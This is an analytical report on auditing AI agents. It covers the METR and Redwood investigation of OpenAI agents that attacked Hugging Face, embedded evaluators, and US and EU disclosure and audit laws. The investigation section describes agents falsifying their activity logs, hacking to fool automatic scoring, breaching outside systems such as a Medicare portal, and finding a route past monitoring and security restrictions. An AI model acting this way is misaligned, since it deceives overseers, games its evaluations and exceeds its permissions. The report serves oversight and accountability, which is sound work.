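Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is Redwood's chief scientist, and another version of the report by Wijk and colleagues describes him as contracting with METR. The two organisations published one joint report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

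OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that it was working with both organisations. On the same day, the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last question, and the others resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July.

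The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs, and how the behaviour arose in training. METR considers the last of these one of the central questions for any inquiry of this kind, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators could therefore describe in great detail what the agents did, but could not explain where the tendency came from.

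The auditors spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' raw reasoning. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

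### How more records changed the findings

On the first visit, in late July, Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received another 200, but they didn't get the complete message board until late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the selected transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%, which meant the investigators had been working with less than a third of the relevant activity.

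OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time a simple search had picked out every agent that touched the main message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the responsible agent for 99. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with up to about 5% of messages coming from agents outside the set, so the records were now close to complete. The same check would test the coverage of a public index.

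The extra records changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. The investigators didn't discover until their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This happened in about 7% of the transcripts, and an earlier search for deception had missed it. All the cases they saw were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Auditors of deployed agents also can't assume that an agent's log is accurate, at least if the agent can reach the software that writes it.

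The investigators also corrected the public account of the agents' motive. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's first disclosure, had described a break-in to steal the benchmark's solutions. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many already believed that their tasks were impossible. No outside test could have established this, and Hugging Face's own logs would have recorded the intrusion but not the agents' reasoning.

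### What the investigators could not settle

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators couldn't read them in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an act it described was malicious and deceptive.

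Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it could have deliberately misled them without their noticing. A model from another company could have repeated part of the analysis as a check, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's software read its confidential records.

The investigators lacked the evidence to explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The agreed period also excluded the following week, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the investigators had no transcripts from that week.

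OpenAI's technical report covers part of what the agreement excluded. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised software offline. It resumed the evaluations two days later and did not notice suspicious activity again until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. These admissions are plausible because they are unfavourable to the company. But Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI writes that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, objects that the report includes almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees, which leaves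 readers little to check it against.

For customers, the most important claim in OpenAI's report is that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The investigators thought the production classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions if they had been on, but they had no mandate to test this.

In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. They also found a potential way for Codex agents to get past security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. Codex is one of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, so this finding concerns a deployed agent. OpenAI told the evaluators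 that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

### Three levels of access

Auditors' access to an AI company can vary in many ways. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026. AVERI distinguishes four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Dividing access into three levels is enough to show which claims about an agent an auditor can check.

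| Access | Claims the auditor can check | Claims out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product only, as a customer | The agent asks before paying; it identifies itself to websites; it resists a given attack | How often it fails for real customers; whether the company ran the tests it describes |
| Model interface, sometimes with safeguards off or reasoning visible | The model lacks dangerous knowledge; the safeguards make a difference | Approval steps and permissions in the finished product; past incidents |
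| Internal records and staff | Rates of past failures; how the company tested the agent; what it did after an alert | Anything the company didn't log or didn't hand over |

Each level has its own strengths, so the third doesn't replace the first. The booking agent's logs might show no unapproved payments last month only because no attacker had tried to cause one. A tester with an ordinary account could try to cause one in an afternoon.

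The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release test of ChatGPT Agent combined features of the second and third levels because the institute could also read OpenAI's internal policy text. The public has only OpenAI's summary of the seven universal attacks the institute found, and no retest of the repaired safeguards.

The institute had a similar problem with a later model, GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak with six hours of expert effort. OpenAI says it fixed the flaw and that its external testing campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity attacks. But the institute could not verify the final configuration. An auditor's deep access is of limited use to customers if it ends before the developer finishes the version they will get.

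The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent as a whole product, covering both the model and the software around it. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer an agent was using and impersonate its user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with an attack on the model that worked about half the time. A test of the model alone would have missed the software flaws, and a conventional security test might have dismissed them.

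### What an audit report should state

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also led the 2025 AI Agent Index, proposes that every report on an AI evaluation explain six things about the evaluation's context. The paper found that most existing reports left out crucial information, such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and their access to the model, and that most regulations and frameworks give little guidance on reporting.

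The report on the Hugging Face incident does far better than that. The table applies the six headings to it.

| Heading | What Wijk and colleagues disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Auditor identity | Three named researchers and their employers |
| Scope | Seven questions, the dates, and a list of exclusions |
| Methodology | Sampling tests, searches by AI agents, and errors those agents made |
| Resource access | Datasets, interviews, computing credits, and no access to the main model |
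| Process integrity | No payment; OpenAI's right to redact; their wish to keep a good relationship |
| Review mechanisms | Several rounds of feedback from OpenAI, with dates |

This context affects how much weight the findings deserve, because a reader who knew only that outsiders had reviewed 1,300 transcripts might assume that people had read them.

### Payment, redaction and the next invitation

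METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. Few non-profits could easily pay that much, so even an unpaid auditor may depend on the company for the models it needs to read the company's records.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except for a high-level account of the scope and terms. The investigators state at the top that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The company also limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning; the private version had more than 100. Readers can therefore check fewer of the investigators' interpretations than OpenAI can.

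The most revealing disclosure is in a footnote, where Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This influenced their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Unlike the assessors who issue compliance certificates, METR did not risk losing a paying client, but it did risk losing future access.

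In a comment on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong, one reader criticizes OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wants investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. An agency with legal powers wouldn't depend on the company to invite it back. The voluntary arrangement did have the advantage of speed, as the investigators were at work nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

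The terms of the monitoring exercise were worse for the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers can't judge whether the redactions mattered.

### Embedded evaluators after the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can follow a model's development, while the Hugging Face investigators arrived after something had gone wrong.

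Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator within weeks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that it chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture doesn't meet that standard.

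Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, looks more independent. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk evaluation team, and Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything, with exclusions for user data, legal matters and model architecture. METR will publish an analysis that Anthropic can't block, though the company can request redactions in a few categories fixed in advance. Excluding user data protects customers' privacy but would make it hard to count how often a deployed agent such as Claude Code had acted without approval, unless Anthropic supplied anonymous totals.

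In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That could hinder evaluators, who rely on employees to tell them which records to request.

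OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms of the assessments, and two of the evaluators have described their own terms.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
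| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet final |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, especially during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some publication |

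*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full results. Under that rule, Transluce could not have told the public about the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

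Interviews are also restricted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak with. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if others approach the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

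Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These are better terms than METR and Redwood had for the monitoring exercise.

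The programme falls short of Altman's promise, as thezvi and the three dismissed researchers argue. OpenAI concedes that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. He still welcomes them, since nobody forced the company to admit credible evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* qualifies this slightly, reporting that OpenAI also presented the programme as support for its commitments under September's voluntary White House accord.

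Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest, and Apollo's four months in mid-March, so most of the evidence on whether embedding auditors works is still to come. Little of it will concern products, because OpenAI describes the first assessments as focused on models during training and internal use. They will not test, for example, ChatGPT Work with access to a company's email.

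## Laws that require disclosure or audits of AI agents

No American law required OpenAI to admit embedded evaluators, so it could choose them and set most of their terms. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Other new laws require developers to publish safety documents or report incidents. Most of these duties apply to large foundation models, so companies have to disclose much less about the agents built on them.

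### Who has to disclose what

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share most of their wording.

All three concern "frontier models". *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines these as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

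| Law | Who has the duty | What they must provide | What the public sees | Who checks | Attaches to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions; yearly incident totals | State officials | Model |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | The same, and a statement of ownership | The same, and a list of large developers | A new state office; the attorney general | Model |
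| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | The same as New York, and a yearly audit | The same as New York, and a redacted audit report | An outside auditor; the attorney general | Model |
| SB 813 (California) | Organisations that want official status as verifiers | Qualifications and methods | The state's criteria | A state agency | Model or agent, but no developer has to take part |
| AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors | Registration details | A public registry | The same agency | Auditor |
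| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Technical documents; incident reports for the most powerful models | A summary of the training data | The EU's AI Office | Model |
| EU AI Act, AI notices | Providers of systems that deal with people | A notice that the system is an AI | The notice | National authorities | Agent |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls and audits | Whatever the companies publish | Nobody with legal power to enforce it | Company |

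SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card or model card. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

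A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If the booking agent sent a traveller's passport scan to a thief, the harm would fall far below this threshold.

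SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This is one of the few provisions that directly address whether disclosures are true. It wouldn't cover a false statement about Comet's browsing history switch, though ordinary consumer law might.

The RAISE Act differs mainly in who runs it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. That version creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Some summaries still describe the older version. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists New York's threshold as 100 casualties and its minimum computing cost as $100 million,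 but the rewritten text has a threshold of 50 and no minimum cost.

### What the Illinois audit covers

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor a legal right to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can still restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Wijk and colleagues had no legal right to such material when they investigated OpenAI's agents.

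The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, an incentive problem Zeltser criticises in SOC 2 and AIUC-1 audits.

The audit report must name the people involved and describe their methods, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest. These requirements match most of the six headings that *Audit Cards* proposes. The main omission is the review process, so the auditor doesn't have to state whether the developer commented on a draft or asked for changes. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but can redact trade secrets and security details. State officials are entitled only to the redacted version.

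The Act limits the audit to compliance with its section on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties, although Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor would examine it mainly through the developer's framework, which must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

The auditor also doesn't have to test any product. If OpenAI promised in its framework to test each new model for hacking ability, the auditor would check that OpenAI had done so. If the framework didn't cover when an agent must ask before paying, the auditor would have no reason to look at approval steps. In this respect the audit resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 assessment.

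### Who will do the audits

Illinois may have trouble finding auditors for the AI developers its law covers. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the law describes a profession that does not exist. California is trying to create one with SB 813 and AB 1405, which both became law on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to show technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls this a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessment. But the final text, reposted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly does not require any developer to hire a verifier. A developer that chooses an audit against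 one of the law's standards gets a modest legal benefit, because a court can consider the audit in a lawsuit over harm, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

SB 813 covers any AI "system or model", so an official verifier could assess Comet or a Breeze agent as a whole. But the verifier's annual reports to the state would describe its methods and funding, not the products it had assessed.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest, and the public can report misconduct. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

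SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a security firm that attacks a shopping agent at a buyer's request probably won't need to register. The registry comes a year after the first Illinois audits are due.

### The EU's notice rule and the White House Accord

The EU AI Act regulates both models and finished systems. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give companies that build on a model the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. HubSpot, for example, can therefore get information about OpenAI's models that HubSpot's customers can't see. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

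Article 50 applies directly to many agents. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the duty applies from 2 August 2026. It should help the shoe shop's customers, who may not otherwise know that a Breeze agent answered their email. A shop that runs the agent under its own name might also count as a provider, and HubSpot could not then take on the whole duty for it.

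The notice rule governs how a product behaves and doesn't require its maker to publish anything. The 21 agents for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented AI notice could therefore all comply with Article 50 in Europe without any change to their entries in the Index. The rule also wouldn't settle whether Comet has to identify itself to Amazon's store, because it protects people rather than websites.

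The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is voluntary. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of controls and audits. Perplexity and HubSpot are not among them. No official could fine a company for breaking its commitments, though it might get bad press. The Accord probably can't replace the state rules either. Illinois lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, and an agreement signed by companies doesn't obviously fit any of these.

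### How the laws apply to three products

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent before any of the three state laws took effect. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026, but it did not require a separate card for the product. The law requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. OpenAI could therefore give an existing model a browser, a payment form and permission to buy without asking, and this would not trigger the requirement, even though the agent had changed a great deal, because the model itself would be the same.

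A lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers agents, because it defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a "machine-based system" that can influence physical or virtual environments, which would also describe an agent. But a frontier model has to pass the training threshold, and software such as a payment form isn't trained.

Perplexity relies partly on other companies' models for Comet, and those companies have to report on their models. Perplexity would have duties under the state laws only if it had trained a frontier model. Under California's definition, the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, the required computing power, so fine-tuning another company's model would probably not be enough.

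HubSpot has none of these duties for Breeze as long as it runs the agents on OpenAI's models. Its revenue makes no difference, because a company must be a frontier developer to count as a large frontier developer. The shop that turns off approval for password resets doesn't have to disclose anything either.

The next table shows what each law could add to the Index's eight safety fields. SB 813, AB 1405 and the White House Accord have no column because none of them requires a developer to publish this information. "AI Office only" means information that developers of the most powerful models must keep for regulators or send to them.

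| Safety field | SB 53 and RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrails | Measures against catastrophic risks | The same | AI Office only |
| Sandboxing | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Risks evaluated | Catastrophic risks of the model | The same | AI Office only |
| Internal safety evaluations | Summary of results for those risks | The same | AI Office only |
| Third-party testing | Extent of outside involvement | The same; the audit belongs under compliance | AI Office only |
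| Benchmarks | Empty | Empty | AI Office only |
| Bug bounty | A contact address, but no programme | The same | Empty |
| Known incidents | Empty; totals without names | Empty; totals without names | AI Office only |

The state laws could therefore provide some information for four fields and a contact address for a fifth, but all of it concerns the model or its developer. If the Index's rule against counting model tests alone is read strictly, the laws would fill none of the eight fields for Comet or Breeze. They would add little to OpenAI's voluntary card for ChatGPT Agent, though they would stop OpenAI from withdrawing the model information that the laws cover.

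### Which incidents companies must report

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

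The fourth kind doesn't require harm, but it excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it. New York and Illinois use essentially the same list. Fischer and Presta conclude that no known case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met the definition.

How the law applies to the July attack on Hugging Face depends on interpretation. Some agents falsified their logs, and the exclusion might not apply because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the falsifications that investigators saw were small experiments, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that they didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a regulator could reasonably disagree.

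California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a qualifying incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from the time they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In all three states, a developer must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Companies have been much slower when they set their own deadlines. Fischer and Presta describe how an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In another case, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

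The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The Act defines serious incidents as those that cause death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property, and the attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. The Office may therefore have to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to report the attack.

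Even a full incident report may never become public. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals, so customers won't be able to tell whether an incident involved an agent they use. California's first public summary is due from 2027, New York's summaries begin in 2028, and Illinois's first is due by 2029.

A reporting rule for agents would need a different trigger. Deaths and billion-dollar losses are too rare for customers to learn anything about approval steps from them, but reporting every mistake would be unworkable. If an agent completed a million tasks a day and made an unapproved purchase in one of every 100,000, its maker would have to file ten reports a day. A more sensible rule would require an individual report and a prompt warning to the victim whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, and quarterly totals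 for unapproved purchases. Under such a rule, the Medicare breach would have had to be reported without anyone deciding whether it was catastrophic.

### Should agents have their own disclosure rules?

California's legislature explained in SB 53 that it was requiring disclosure because large developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The case for disclosure is stronger for agents, since more than half of the Index's safety fields are blank. A common rule would also help companies that already publish unfavourable test results, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Agent, because their competitors would have to do the same.

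Two Indian executives quoted in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) disagree about where to place the duty. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured wants a regulator for high-risk and frontier AI that can demand tests, investigate incidents and delay releases. Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X would keep rules for models voluntary, at least until an Indian laboratory trains a frontier model, and make them binding where companies deploy AI in areas such as hiring, credit and insurance. His proposal is nearly the reverse of the American laws. It suits a country that mostly deploys foreign models, and it would also suit HubSpot's customers, whose risks depend heavily on triggers and permissions that OpenAI doesn't control.

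Mangalwedhe reasonably warns that a blanket law could be costly for start-ups that build on other companies' models. At two working days per test, ten tests of one agent would take a month of one person's time, which HubSpot could easily spare but a company of five might not. Legislators could exempt small companies, as the states do with their $500 million threshold for heavier duties. They could also start by requiring disclosure of facts that need no testing, such as which actions require approval by default and how a user stops the agent. Oversight also costs governments money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the auditor scheme.

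Trade secrets are a weaker objection. Any customer can see whether an agent asks for approval before paying, so a company can hardly claim that its default settings are secret. The state laws already let a company redact more sensitive material if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. A company could redact too much, but an auditor with the right to see unredacted documents, as in Illinois, could catch this.

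Disclosure can help attackers decide where to start. For example, OpenAI's card revealed that its model was weakest against attacks that made it fetch private data first. Companies can reduce this risk by publishing failure rates without the successful prompts, and by withholding details of a flaw until they have fixed it. Some risk remains, but secrecy probably hurts buyers more than attackers, because attackers can test a public product themselves and most buyers don't have the time or skill to do so.

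The objection that disclosure produces paperwork without safety is harder to answer, because it is partly true of the existing laws. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Large developers must also comply with their own frameworks, so a company that promises little has less to violate. The fines are also small, with a maximum in New York and Illinois of $1 million for a first violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

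Agent-level rules could avoid much of this by requiring numbers instead of policies. A vendor would have to publish how often the complete product obeyed hidden instructions in a standard test, with its default settings and the number of attempts. Readers could then see when an answer was incomplete. Companies might train their agents to pass the test, so the tester would have to keep changing the attacks.

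New York could require more disclosure about agents without a new statute. Its RAISE Act office can consider further reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency, and could require frontier developers to report results on their own agents. OpenAI would then have to report results for ChatGPT Work. The office probably couldn't require the same of HubSpot for Breeze, because the Act applies only to frontier models and puts its reporting duties on the companies that train them.
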